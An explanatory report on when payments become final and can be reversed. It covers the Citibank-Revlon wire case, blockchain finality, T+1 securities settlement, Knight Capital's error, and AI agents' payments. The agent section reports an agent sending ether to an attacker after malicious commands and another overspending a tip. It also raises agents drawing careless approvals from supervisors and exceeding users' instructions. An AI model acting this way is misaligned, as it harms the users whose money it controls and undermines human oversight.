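In one of the largest payment errors on record, recipients refused to return money that Citibank had wired by mistake. The federal appeal judgment, the Second Circuit's *In re* (2022), describes the error. Citibank was the agent for the lenders on a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, which repaid the rest of the loan, though it was not due until September 2023.

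Five of the lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a share in a new one. The easiest way to record this in Citibank's software was to enter the whole loan as repaid and direct the principal to an internal account. The software sent payments out by default. To keep the principal in the bank, staff had to enter the internal account in three separate fields, but the employee who prepared the payment filled in only one.

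Citibank required three people to review a payment like this. The second employee and the senior manager who gave final approval shared the first employee's belief that one field was enough, so neither caught the mistake. The software then warned that funds would leave the bank but did not give the amount. The second employee clicked "yes" because the interest was supposed to leave.

He discovered the error himself at about 9 a.m. the next day, during a routine comparison of the previous day's debits and credits. Staff first blamed the software. At about 2:25 p.m., some 20 hours after the wires went out, Citibank began asking the lenders to return the principal.

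Investment managers acting for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million. Ten managers, acting for 126 lenders, refused to return about $500 million. They had a strong financial reason to refuse, because the loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. A lender owed $1 million could have sold its claim for $300,000 at most, but had now been paid in full. Most of the ten were also in dispute with Revlon and Citibank over the loan's collateral, and had authorised a lawsuit about it before the money arrived.

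Citibank began suing on 17 August. The trial court promptly barred the managers from moving the money and held a trial in December. In February 2021, Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money.

The law usually requires people to return money they receive by mistake. Park (2022), in *In re*, a separate opinion in the appeal, called this a "commonsense rule". New York recognises an exception called discharge for value. A creditor may keep a mistaken payment if it pays off a genuine debt and the creditor neither misled the payer nor had notice of the mistake.

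New York's highest court applied this exception to wires in *Banque Worms v. BankAmerica* (1991). A company had told its bank to repay a loan of nearly $2 million, then changed its mind, but the bank sent the money anyway. The court let the lender keep it, reasoning that someone who is owed money and knows of no error should be able to treat the payment as complete. It tied this conclusion to Article 4A's aims, which include speed, certainty and finality.

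Furman considered himself bound by that decision. In his judgment, published on Justia as *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, he noted that the payments matched the debt to the penny. He thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for the lenders to assume that such a sophisticated bank had made an error that appeared to be unprecedented. The ruling depended on what the lenders knew when the money arrived, so Citibank's notices the next day came too late. Without the earlier decision, Furman might not have let the lenders keep the money, because Citibank had alerted them within a day and nothing suggested that they had relied on the payment to their detriment in the meantime.

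Very large errors may be less unusual than he supposed. A lawyer found five mistaken wires reported since 2014, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). The lawyer had worked on a brief urging the appeal court not to put finality above fairness. The count doesn't show whether any of these wires exactly repaid a debt, as Citibank's did.

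In September 2022, the Second Circuit overturned Furman's judgment for two reasons. The lenders were not yet entitled to the money, because the loan was not due for another three years when Citibank paid them. The court also held that they had notice of the mistake, because several warning signs would have led a prudent person to make enquiries if doing so could avoid a loss. For example, the lenders had not received the advance notice of early repayment that the loan agreement required. None of the ten managers contacted Citibank or Revlon to ask whether the payment was intentional.

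Some of the lenders asked for a rehearing (ABI, *Citigroup's $500 Million Win Spurs Revlon Lenders to Seek Rehearing*). By December, all ten managers had agreed to return the remaining $504 million, and Furman dismissed the case (Bloomberg News, *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory*).

### Final payments that recipients still owe back

Citibank's wires were final in August 2020 and remained so throughout the case, including the appeal. Citibank won on a claim for restitution, so the lenders owed it an equivalent sum and had to make a new payment. A bank that tries to recover money from a recipient under section 4A-205 or 4A-211 also relies on the law of restitution.

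A restitution claim recovers money only if the recipient can pay, and the recipient may have a defence. Besides discharge for value, New York law protects a recipient who has changed their position so much in reliance on the payment that repayment would be unjust. If the Revlon loan had been due and the lenders had no reason to suspect a mistake, they could probably have kept Citibank's money, as the lender did in *Banque Worms*.

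Citibank noticed its error within about 15 hours but needed about 28 months to recover the last $504 million. Acting quickly still helped. Many lenders returned their share when asked, and the court froze the rest within days, before the managers could pass it on. Citibank also knew who had the money, and the sum was large enough to justify a long lawsuit. If the office sued its supplier for $3,600, its legal costs could exceed what it recovered.

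Citibank's staff found the error the next morning, so an overnight hold might have prevented the lawsuit. But they found it by comparing payments that had already gone through. A hold would have helped only if someone had reviewed the pending payments and noticed that $894 million was about to leave the bank. The hold would also have delayed the $7.8 million in interest that Citibank meant to pay.

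## What does finality mean on a blockchain?

A blockchain payment is final once nobody can realistically replace the record that contains it. Depending on the network, this takes between a fraction of a second and about an hour. The payer usually has no right to cancel during that time, and there is no bank between her and the recipient to send a recall request.

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, called nodes, that each keep a copy. It grows in batches of transactions called blocks, each referring to the one before. A user pays by signing a transaction with a secret key and sending it to the network. The nodes check that the signature is valid and that the payer has not already spent the money. Like the banks in earlier sections, they cannot check whether an agent should have ordered 10 printer cartridges or 100.

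Finality on Bitcoin is probabilistic, so the chance of a payment being reversed keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. On Ethereum and Solana it is explicit, because participants vote and the network's rules then mark a block as final.

### Confirmations on Bitcoin

Bitcoin's miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, and one of them succeeds about every 10 minutes. If two versions of the ledger exist, nodes follow the one that took more computing work to produce. *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper that introduced the system, published under the pseudonym Nakamoto, examines how a dishonest payer could exploit this rule.

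Suppose the office pays its supplier in bitcoin and he ships the cartridges. Meanwhile, the office secretly mines another version of the ledger in which it sends the same coins back to itself. If this version overtakes the public one, the nodes adopt it and the payment to the supplier disappears. The office can take back only its own payments this way, because it cannot forge anyone else's signature.

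The supplier can protect himself by waiting, because each block that miners add after his payment is more work the office would have to redo to reverse it. Many recipients wait for six blocks, or about an hour.

Nakamoto calculated the chance that an attacker who is z blocks behind will ever catch up. If the attacker has a share q of the computing power and the honest miners have a larger share p, the chance is (q/p)^z. For an attacker with 10% of the power who is six blocks behind, that is (1/9)^6, or about 1 in 530,000.

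The real risk is higher because the attacker has also been mining while the supplier waited. Nakamoto estimated that the attacker finds λ = z × q/p blocks on average in that time, which comes to two-thirds of a block here. The full formula weighs each number of blocks the attacker might have found, k, by its probability:

P = 1 − Σ (from k = 0 to z) of [λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!] × [1 − (q/p)^(z−k)]

An attacker with 10% of the network's mining power has a 0.0002428 probability of overturning a payment after six blocks, or about one in 4,100.

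Nakamoto's formula is an approximation that Meni Rosenfeld later corrected, according to *A Combinatorial-Probabilistic Analysis of Bitcoin Attacks* (Georgiadis and Zeilberger, 2018). Nakamoto assumed that the honest miners take exactly the average time to find their blocks. If they take longer, the attacker has more time to catch up. Allowing for this raises the figure to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

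How long a recipient should wait depends heavily on the attacker's share of the computing power. By Nakamoto's formula, the following waits bring the risk below 0.1%.

| Attacker's share of computing power | Blocks to wait | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 30% | 24 | 4 hours |
| 40% | 89 | 15 hours |
| 45% | 340 | 57 hours |

An attacker with at least half of the network's computing power will eventually catch up with the honest chain. Nakamoto expected such an attacker to earn more by mining honestly, because miners receive new coins for the blocks they add. Bitcoin therefore has no single moment of finality. Each recipient chooses how much risk to accept, and a café can reasonably wait for fewer blocks than a car dealer.

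### Votes on Ethereum and Solana

Ethereum replaces the mining race with votes by validators, who each deposit some of the network's currency, ether, as a stake. Some validators vote on the latest block in each 12-second slot, and every validator votes once per epoch, which is 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes. A block becomes final after two epochs, about 12.8 minutes, as Ethereum's co-founder Buterin explained in *Epochs and slots all the way down* (2024).

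Most payments take a little longer because they arrive partway through an epoch. *Protocol Consensus*, a draft by researchers working on Ethereum, adds half an epoch for this, which gives an average of 16 minutes. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fast Confirmation Rule* gives a range of 13 to 19 minutes in normal conditions. According to the *single slot finality* page on Ethereum's website, the wait gives validators on ordinary home computers enough time to process the votes.

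Before a block is final, the network can still switch to a different version of the ledger and drop a payment, though LambdaClass' *Finality in leanConsensus* describes this as a theoretical possibility. Once the block is final, a switch would be extremely expensive. Finalising a block takes the votes of validators holding two-thirds of the stake, so if validators finalised two conflicting blocks, holders of at least a third of the stake must have voted for both. The network could identify these validators and destroy their deposits.

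A third of the validators can also stop finalisation by withholding their votes. The draft considers raising the voting threshold to around 80%, so that a smaller minority could halt finality after a serious software bug. A halt would affect the whole network, and validators would have no reason to use it for one office's mistaken payment.

Recipients who don't want to wait 16 minutes can use the Fast Confirmation Rule, which indicates in about 13 seconds whether a block is likely to stay in the ledger permanently. This is reliable only if messages between honest validators arrive within about eight seconds and honest validators hold at least 75% of the stake. A supplier might accept it for a $40 order but wait for full finality before shipping $4,000 of goods.

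Ethereum's developers want to shorten the wait for finality. Buterin wrote in 2024 that "nobody cares to wait that long", and the draft estimates that finalising in one round of voting instead of two could cut the time by up to 40%. The next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, focuses on other changes, such as how validators obtain blocks and process transactions in parallel. The developers plan to activate it on a test network on 15 December 2026 but have not set a date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

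Solana has already made a much larger cut. The Block's *Anza's Alpenglow goes live on Solana, cutting finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026) reports that validators switched to a new voting system, Alpenglow, on 21 October 2026, reducing finality from 12.8 seconds to about 150 milliseconds. The 150-millisecond figure comes from Anza, the company that built Alpenglow. Crypto Valley Journal's *Solana Alpenglow upgrade to cut finality to 150 milliseconds* (2026), written before the launch, explains that a block is final after about 100 milliseconds if validators with at least 80% of the stake approve it in the first round, and after about 150 by a slower route if approval is between 60% and 80%. It also notes that Solana described 150 milliseconds as an expectation at the time.

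### The wait protects the recipient

On all three networks, waiting protects the recipient against a rewritten ledger but gives the payer no right to cancel. Suppose the office's agent pays $4,000 in ether by mistake and the manager notices five minutes later. The block containing the payment will not be final for perhaps another 10 minutes, but she still cannot cancel, because validators do not take cancellation requests. The only way to remove the payment would be the kind of attack that the voting system is designed to prevent.

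The wait therefore works like a settlement lag, and payers lose very little when finality gets faster. When Solana cut its wait by more than 12 seconds, recipients could rely on their money sooner, and payers lost no right to take it back.

Even after a mistaken blockchain payment is final, the recipient may still owe the money back, as the Revlon lenders did with Citibank's wires. But the payment goes to an address, a string of characters that need not be linked to a name. Nakamoto recommended using a new address for every transaction to protect users' privacy. A payer who sends money to a stranger's address by mistake may therefore not know whom to sue.

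### Ways to stop or undo a payment

A payer can sometimes replace a payment before a block includes it. On Bitcoin, she signs a second transaction that sends the same coins back to herself and offers a higher fee. On Ethereum, she signs a new transaction with the same serial number as the pending one. Whoever builds the next block decides which version to include, and usually earns more by choosing the one with the higher fee. Once a block includes the original payment, the replacement has no effect because the money has already moved.

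This chance lasts around 10 minutes on Bitcoin and often only seconds on Ethereum, unless the network is busy or the original fee was low. A program that compares each payment with the manager's request might react in time, but the manager herself almost certainly would not.

In 2016, Ethereum's users undid a theft by changing the ledger's rules. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that holds and pays out money automatically. An attacker found a flaw that let them withdraw the same share of the fund repeatedly, and used it to take a large part of the fund's ether. The fund's code prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks.

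Ethereum's developers used those weeks to write software that moved the ether to a contract from which the investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the software, a change called a hard fork. A minority refused because they believed nobody should alter the ledger, and they continued the old version as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

The fork shows that people can override an immutable ledger if enough of them agree, but doing so is too difficult for any network to attempt over a $4,000 order. The theft affected a large share of Ethereum's users, and the lock on the stolen ether gave them time to argue. Without the lock, the attacker could have sold the ether to people who knew nothing about the theft, and any fix would have taken money from those buyers.

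Stablecoins offer a more practical remedy because a company controls them. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers such as Circle and Tether can freeze the tokens at an address by adding it to a list in the token's contract. Some can also confiscate the tokens. The issuer decides whether to act, and mostly does so when a crime is suspected or a court or government orders it.

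Suppose a thief tricks the office's agent into sending $4,000 in stablecoins. If the issuer freezes the thief's address that afternoon, the thief cannot spend the tokens, but the office gets its money back only if the issuer or a court takes a further step. If the thief has already exchanged the tokens for ether, the freeze comes too late. The issuer would have little reason to intervene against an honest supplier who received $4,000 for 100 cartridges, because the supplier has committed no crime.

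The last case, withdrawing money from an optimistic rollup, looks most like a reversal window but is not one. An optimistic rollup is a separate network that processes transactions cheaply and posts the results to Ethereum. A contract on Ethereum accepts these results unless someone proves them wrong, so users who move money from the rollup back to Ethereum must wait through a challenge period of roughly seven days.

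During that week, a challenger can show that the rollup's operator miscalculated a result, for instance by crediting a user with money she never had. The contract then resolves the dispute, though on some rollups a committee can intervene. The office's payment would survive any challenge, because the agent signed it and the account held enough money. The supplier doesn't have to wait out the week if he is happy to spend the $4,000 within the rollup.

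### Should agents make payments that nobody can reverse?

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that blockchains make harm by AI agents harder to reverse. In conventional finance, banks hold the money, so a bank or government can halt a transfer or freeze an account. Blockchain designers deliberately removed this point of control. When an agent sends money to the wrong address, usually nobody can reverse the transfer, whether the cause was a bug, a criminal or an agent pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

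Their examples include AIxbt, an agent that sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had given it malicious commands, and Lobstar Wilde, which gave away tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. They also worry about smart contracts. If an agent publishes a contract that runs a pyramid scheme, the contract can keep taking money from new victims after the operator shuts the agent down, because in most cases nobody can delete the contract.

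The comparison with banks holds for cards and bank debits, but much less well for wires and instant payments, which are also final. The sender of a wire, though, usually knows who received the money and can ask a court to freeze it, as Citibank could. When a thief uses an anonymous address, the sender has no known recipient to pursue, so the difference may lie more in enforcement after the payment than in finality itself.

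Marino and Juels acknowledge the exceptions, including stablecoin freezes and Ethereum's rollback, and accept that these make the dangers milder. This concession matters particularly for agents, because the x402 payment protocol lets websites charge them in stablecoins. Marino and Juels's argument is stronger for ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them, and stronger still for harmful contracts, which have no close equivalent at a bank.

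Several of their proposed remedies would act before a payment is sent. They suggest spending limits, wallets that need a person's signature as well as the agent's, and mandatory human approval for stablecoin payments that look unusual. They also suggest research into reversible transactions, and warn that an agent might learn to get careless approvals from its human supervisors.

Xu (2026) argues the opposite in *The Agent Economy*, that agents need settlement that neither side can reverse. A person who breaks a contract can be taken to court, but an agent has no legal status, so nobody can sue it, fine it or make it testify. If one agent hires another to run a calculation, the worker needs another assurance that it will be paid. Xu proposes a smart contract that takes the buyer's money at the start and releases it when the worker submits a mathematical proof that the calculation is complete.

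Nakamoto had made a similar argument about human sellers. If buyers can reverse payments, merchants must distrust their customers and ask them for more information, and the cost of settling disputes makes small sales uneconomic. Xu applies this argument to much smaller payments of $0.001 for a single answer from an AI model. Any bank would have to spend more than that to investigate a complaint.

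The claim that nobody can sue an agent matters less while a person or company is responsible for the agent. If the office's agent refused to pay for the cartridges, the supplier would sue the office. Xu accepts that today's agents depend on people who hold the bank account or the keys, and wants to end that dependence. So the argument applies mainly to a future in which agents own their own money. Even then, the inability to sue an agent is also a reason to want some means of reversal, because a payer who sends it too much has no one to claim the money back from.

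Xu's example also involves a delay. The worker does not receive the money until the proof arrives, so the arrangement is a form of escrow. It stops the buyer from withdrawing the money at will but doesn't require the payment to become final when the buyer sends it.

The method also wouldn't work for most purchases, because a contract can check a mathematical proof but not the contents of a box of cartridges. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, finds that many systems treat a successful transfer as the end of the transaction, even if the seller never delivers. And if a courier's record confirmed that 100 cartridges had arrived, the contract would release the full $4,000, because the agent had ordered 100.

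Irreversible settlement makes the most sense for the tiny purchases that x402 handles well, where the buyer gets the result at once and can stop after one bad answer. But an agent stuck in a loop could make four million payments of $0.001 in a day and lose the same $4,000. Zhang and colleagues warn that a limit on each transaction does not catch this. A cap on total daily spending would catch it.

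For larger purchases, the seller needs a more limited guarantee than Xu suggests. The supplier has to know that the office cannot take back the $4,000 on its own once he has shipped the cartridges, but he loses little if the office can still cancel before he starts packing them.

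## What is lost when securities trades settle in one day instead of two?

When share trades settle a day sooner, brokers and investors have less time to correct their records and find the money or shares they owe. They never had a right to cancel before settlement, because a trade binds both sides as soon as they make it.

Settlement one business day after the trade date is called T+1. A trade made on Monday settles on Tuesday, rather than on Wednesday as it did under T+2. The United States moved to T+1 on 28 May 2024. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland plan to follow on 11 October 2027.

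### From trade to settlement

Suppose a fund manager buys 10,000 shares at $50 each for two pension funds. She sends her broker an allocation, which assigns 6,000 shares to one fund and 4,000 to the other. The broker replies with a confirmation of the price, quantity and fees. The manager, or the bank that holds the funds' securities, then agrees that these details are correct, a step called affirmation.

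Meanwhile, a clearing house nets the broker's trades with other brokers. If the broker bought 10,000 of a company's shares that day and sold 9,000, it needs to take delivery of only 1,000. On settlement day, a securities depository moves the shares and the money between accounts. In the United States, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) runs both the clearing house and the depository.

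These steps catch mismatches between the manager's records and the broker's. The account number, quantity or settlement location may differ, as Market Business News' *EU move to next-day securities settlement puts pressure on post-trade operations* explains, and the two firms then need time to find out which is right. But if the manager's software bought 100,000 shares when she wanted 10,000, both sets of records show 100,000 and the trade passes the checks, just as the order for 100 printer cartridges did.

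If she notices the error on Tuesday morning, she can only sell the extra 90,000 shares at the market price. If the price has fallen by $1, the funds lose $90,000 under either timetable. The purchase also settles a day before the sale, so she has to cover $4.5 million for a day. Under T+2, that payment is due on Wednesday, which gives her a day to arrange a loan, but under T+1 it is due within hours.

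### Unsettled trades as credit

Regulators shortened the lag because each side of an unsettled trade depends on the other to perform. The failure of Herstatt Bank is the standard example of this risk. On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed the bank at the end of the working day in Cologne. Other banks had already paid it German marks but never received the dollars they were due in New York, where it was still morning.

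Herstatt's counterparties stood to lose the full sums because they had paid first, though they later recovered part of the money. Settling a day sooner would not have protected them, because the risk arose in the hours between the two payments. Share trades now mostly avoid this risk because the depository exchanges shares and money at the same time. If the seller fails before settlement, the buyer keeps her money but may have to pay more for the same shares elsewhere.

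The size of that risk depends on how many trades are waiting to settle. Suppose a broker buys $10 million of shares from the same seller every day. At the close on Tuesday, the exposure is as follows.

| | T+2 | T+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trades waiting to settle | Monday's and Tuesday's | Tuesday's |
| Value | $20 million | $10 million |
| Extra cost of replacing the shares if prices have risen 5% | $1 million | $500,000 |

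The clearing house takes on this risk by standing between the buyer and the seller. It protects itself by collecting deposits, called margin, from every broker. A broker's deposit grows when the broker has more unsettled trades or the shares become more volatile.

In January 2021, when settlement still took two days, small investors rushed to buy shares in the video game retailer GameStop, many through the broker Robinhood. Early on 28 January, the clearing house asked Robinhood for roughly $3 billion in additional deposits. Robinhood could not use its customers' cash for this, even though they had paid for their shares. It stopped customers from buying GameStop and several other stocks, and the clearing house waived most of the demand that morning.

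The episode angered customers and drew attention to the settlement lag. Firebrand Research, which studies financial technology, writes that T+1 became a major concern for the US and Canadian industries after these events. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) also cited the volatility of 2020 and 2021 when it adopted the T+1 rule. It had already shortened the lag from five days to three, under a rule it adopted in 1993, and then to two in 2017.

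A shorter lag would probably have reduced Robinhood's margin call, but not removed it. Thousands of customers were buying the same volatile stock on the same day, and even one day's purchases would have required a large deposit.

### What changed after May 2024

Under T+2, firms had until 11:30 a.m. Eastern Time on the day after a trade to affirm it, according to A-Team Insight's *New DTCC Report Recommends Best Practices to Achieve T+1 Settlement Success*. The deadline is now 9 p.m. on the trade date. US stock exchanges close at 4 p.m., so for a trade made at the close, the time to resolve a mismatch fell by about three-quarters, from 19.5 hours to five, while the settlement period fell by half.

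Before the move to one-day settlement, DTCC's *T1 Affirmation Report* warned that firms would lose a full day and have only about five hours to deal with problem trades. A trade that misses the affirmation deadline can still settle, but someone usually has to send the instructions separately.

The feared rise in failed trades did not happen. A trade fails if the seller does not deliver the securities, or the buyer does not pay, by the settlement date. The figures below come mainly from DTCC's *T+1 After Action Report* (2024), which it wrote with two trade associations, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) and the Investment Company Institute (ICI).

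| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trades affirmed by 9 p.m. on the trade date | 73% (January 2024) | Nearly 95% |
| Fail rate for trades that the clearing house nets | 2.01% (May 2024) | 2.12% (July 2024) |
| Fail rate for other trades at the depository | 3.24% (May 2024) | 3.31% (July 2024) |
| Average deposits in the clearing fund | $12.8 billion | $9.8 billion |

Firms affirmed trades faster partly by relying less on manual work. In January 2024, 92% of trades already met the evening deadline when software matched the two sides' records and affirmed the trades automatically, but only 51% did when investment managers or their custodian banks affirmed them. By the end of July, the share for trades affirmed by managers or custodians had reached 88%.

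DTCC, SIFMA and ICI led the move to T+1, so they had an interest in reporting a success. But the Ontario Securities Commission, a regulator in Canada, which switched a day earlier, also found that firms had adjusted without major disruption, according to Mondo Visione's *Ontario Securities Commission Analysis Finds No Significant Market Disruption* (2025). Finadium's *OSC publishes findings on post-T+1 settlement fails* reports that the average proportion of traded securities with fails did not change significantly.

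Firms could therefore do without much of the lost day once they changed their procedures. But the fail rates don't measure whether investors now catch fewer mistaken trades. If the fund manager pays for 100,000 unwanted shares on time, the trade counts as a success.

The clearing fund fell by 23%, although the number of days between trade and settlement halved. Netting may explain part of why the fund didn't fall by half as well. If a broker buys a stock on Monday and sells it on Tuesday, the two trades offset each other. If the broker's net position varies randomly from day to day, two days' trades produce a position about √2, or 1.41, times as large as one day's. Moving to one day would then cut the exposure by 1 − 1/√2, or 29%. The clearing house's margin formula also accounts for other risks.

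More than a year after the switch, Barclays Research estimated that margin requirements had fallen by 29%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street’s Transition to T+1 Slashes Trading Costs for Credit* (2025). Brokers can use the money they no longer deposit for other purposes. Barclays also found that one measure of the cost of trading corporate bonds had fallen by 12%.

However, Markets Media's *One Year On From T+1* cites a Bloomberg estimate that the change cost the industry $30 billion. The estimate appeared in a report by a technology vendor and a research firm. If it is right, smaller deposits alone do not justify the cost, because freeing $3 billion saves brokers only $150 million a year at 5% interest. The case for T+1 depends much more on the losses it might prevent when a large broker fails, which are hard to estimate.

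T+1 also made things harder for foreign investors, who often need to buy dollars before they can pay for US shares. Many banks settle currency trades through CLS, which exchanges both currencies together and so removes the risk that Herstatt exposed. Some firms worried that they would miss its evening deadline and have to settle elsewhere without that protection. DTCC said early figures showed that CLS's volumes had stayed in line with past trends.

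### Europe's plans for October 2027

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2075* (2025) requires most securities trades on exchanges and other trading venues to settle within one business day (T+1) from 11 October 2027. It exempts privately negotiated trades, as well as certain securities loans and similar deals whose timing the parties need to choose. Depositories can still settle trades on the same day.

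The regulation relies on a 2024 assessment by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which concluded that T+1 would reduce risk and free money that firms hold as margin. Europe would also benefit from matching the US timetable, a reason the United States did not have in 2024. Without that match, a European investor who sells local shares to buy American ones must pay for the purchase a day before the money from the sale arrives.

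According to Legal 500's *Getting Set For T+1* (2026), the EU's detailed rules were complete by November 2026. From 7 December 2026, professional clients must generally send allocations and confirmations by 11 p.m. Central European Time on the trade date. From October 2027, depositories must require settlement instructions by 11:59 p.m. on the trade date where feasible.

Depositories will also have to make wider use of "hold and release", according to Cyprus Mail's *EU sets October 2027 deadline for single-day trade settlement shift* (2026). This function lets a firm submit an instruction early and keep it from settling until the firm is ready. The pause may help a firm that is waiting for shares to arrive, but it doesn't cancel the trade. EU law imposes cash penalties on firms that fail to settle on time.

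The British plan has the same start date. HM Treasury laid the draft *The Central Securities Depositories (Amendment) (Intended Settlement Date) Regulations 2026* before Parliament. Finance News Network's *Europe Advances Towards One-Day Trade Settlement* reported that industry groups from the EU, the UK and Switzerland have agreed on five testing periods in 2027, the first starting on 1 February.

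ESMA said in 2026 that surveys showed improving awareness of T+1 but uneven progress across markets and firms. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Oct. 11, 2027, T+1 Start as Securities Lenders Address Gaps* (2026) reports unresolved problems with securities lending and tax, citing Bank of England minutes from a September meeting. An investor who has lent out shares and then sells them must get them back in time to deliver them, and T+1 leaves one day less to do so.

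Regulators have no comparable plan for compulsory same-day settlement, or T+0. DTCC argues that it would require a fundamental redesign of trading and settlement, and most respondents to an ESMA consultation thought the costs would largely outweigh the benefits. These are mostly the views of firms that would have to pay for the change. But if every trade settled individually and at once, brokers could no longer net trades against each other and would need much more cash and stock on hand.

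### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's experience suggests that a settlement lag does not protect firms against trading errors. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of the country's trading in listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made millions of unwanted trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million even though trades took three days to settle at the time.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to an update of the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician installed the new code on only seven of eight servers. The update reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, so orders with that setting reactivated the function on the eighth server.

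Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg therefore kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second.

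Knight had missed an early warning. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read such messages. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to an automatic stop.

Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

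The trades were due to settle on Monday 6 August, but each became binding on Knight as soon as it was made. To close its positions, Knight had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold, at market prices that its own orders had moved against it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

The three-day settlement lag gave Knight time to sell its unwanted shares and raise money. On 6 August, investors put in $400 million, which kept the firm in business. But the lag may also have made the error worse by letting Knight buy shares without paying immediately. Knight did not have $3.5 billion in cash, so the software would probably have run out of money much sooner if it had had to pay for each purchase at once. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could also have stopped the software while preserving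 netting.

### When exchanges cancel trades

Stock exchanges can cancel a trade if its price was clearly wrong. Under the US rules in force in 2012, a firm normally had to ask for a review within 30 minutes of the trade. The exchange then compared the trade's price with a reference price, usually the last price before the error. During normal trading hours, the difference had to reach the following thresholds.

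| Stocks affected | Reference price | Minimum difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Up to $25 | 10% |
| Fewer than 5 | Above $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
| Fewer than 5 | Above $50 | 3% |
| 5 to 19 | Any | 10% |
| 20 or more | Any | 30% |

Knight's error affected 154 stocks, so the 30% threshold applied, and exchanges cancelled trades in only six of them. If the error had affected only a single $40 stock, a price difference of 5% would have been enough to cancel the trades.

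The rules help less with widespread errors because cancelling trades harms the people on the other side. Suppose an investor sold shares to Knight for $10,000 and used the money to buy shares in another company. If the exchange cancelled the sale, she would have the first shares back but would still owe $10,000 for the second purchase. A price change across many stocks is also more likely to reflect real news.

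Exchanges had learned the value of fixed thresholds for cancelling trades from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. They cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those before the crash, so someone who had bought at a 65% discount lost the shares, but someone who had bought at a 50% discount kept them. The exchanges chose the 60% figure after the crash, so traders could not have known in advance which trades would stand.

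The test concerns the price, so it does not help someone who buys the wrong quantity at a fair price. The fund manager with 100,000 shares at $50 would have no claim. Under a similar rule for office supplies, the manager whose agent bought 100 cartridges at the usual $40 would have no claim either. Moving from T+2 to T+1 also did not shorten the time for requesting a review, which ended long before settlement even when settlement took three days.

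Since 2013, US exchanges have relied more on preventing trades at extreme prices. For each stock, they set a band around its recent average price, often 5% or 10% on either side, and block trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for at least five minutes. Exchanges now rarely review trades made while the bands apply. The bands would have blocked some of Knight's worst trades, but its software could have kept buying and selling within them.

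## Do existing reversal rights cover a mistake made by an AI agent?

Existing reversal rights usually do not cover an AI agent's mistake in the United States. If a person gives an agent the means to pay, US rules mostly treat its payments as authorised, even when it ignored the person's instructions. To get the money back, the person then needs other grounds, such as a faulty delivery or a shop's returns policy. Consumers in the European Union can also cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days without giving a reason.

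### Why authorisation matters so much

Many reversal rights exist to deal with theft. When a stranger uses a stolen card, the cardholder never agreed to pay, so the law puts most of the loss on the bank. If she did agree, the bank only carried out her instruction, and any complaint about the purchase is mainly between her and the seller.

An agent's mistake falls between these cases. The user agreed that the agent could make payments, but she did not want this one. Her bank cannot easily tell that the payment was a mistake, because it may see what the agent spent but not what she authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) noted this gap in its coverage of a November conference held by The Clearing House, the bank-owned company that runs the RTP network.

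Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller raised the same problem at a payments conference in Miami in September 2026. Until now, a bank has needed proof that the buyer is an authorised payer, but when an agent is paying, he said, the bank needs proof that the agent "has the authority to pay on the buyer's behalf" (Daly, 2026, *Fed’s Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce*).

### Debit cards and transfers from consumers' accounts

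In the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave her card, code or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

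If a woman lends her brother her debit card to buy $40 of groceries and he spends $400, she is liable for the full $400 under the official commentary because she gave him the card. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same reasoning to AI agents. It concludes that once a consumer has supplied her credentials, the law presumes that the agent's transfers are authorised, even if the agent does something she never intended.

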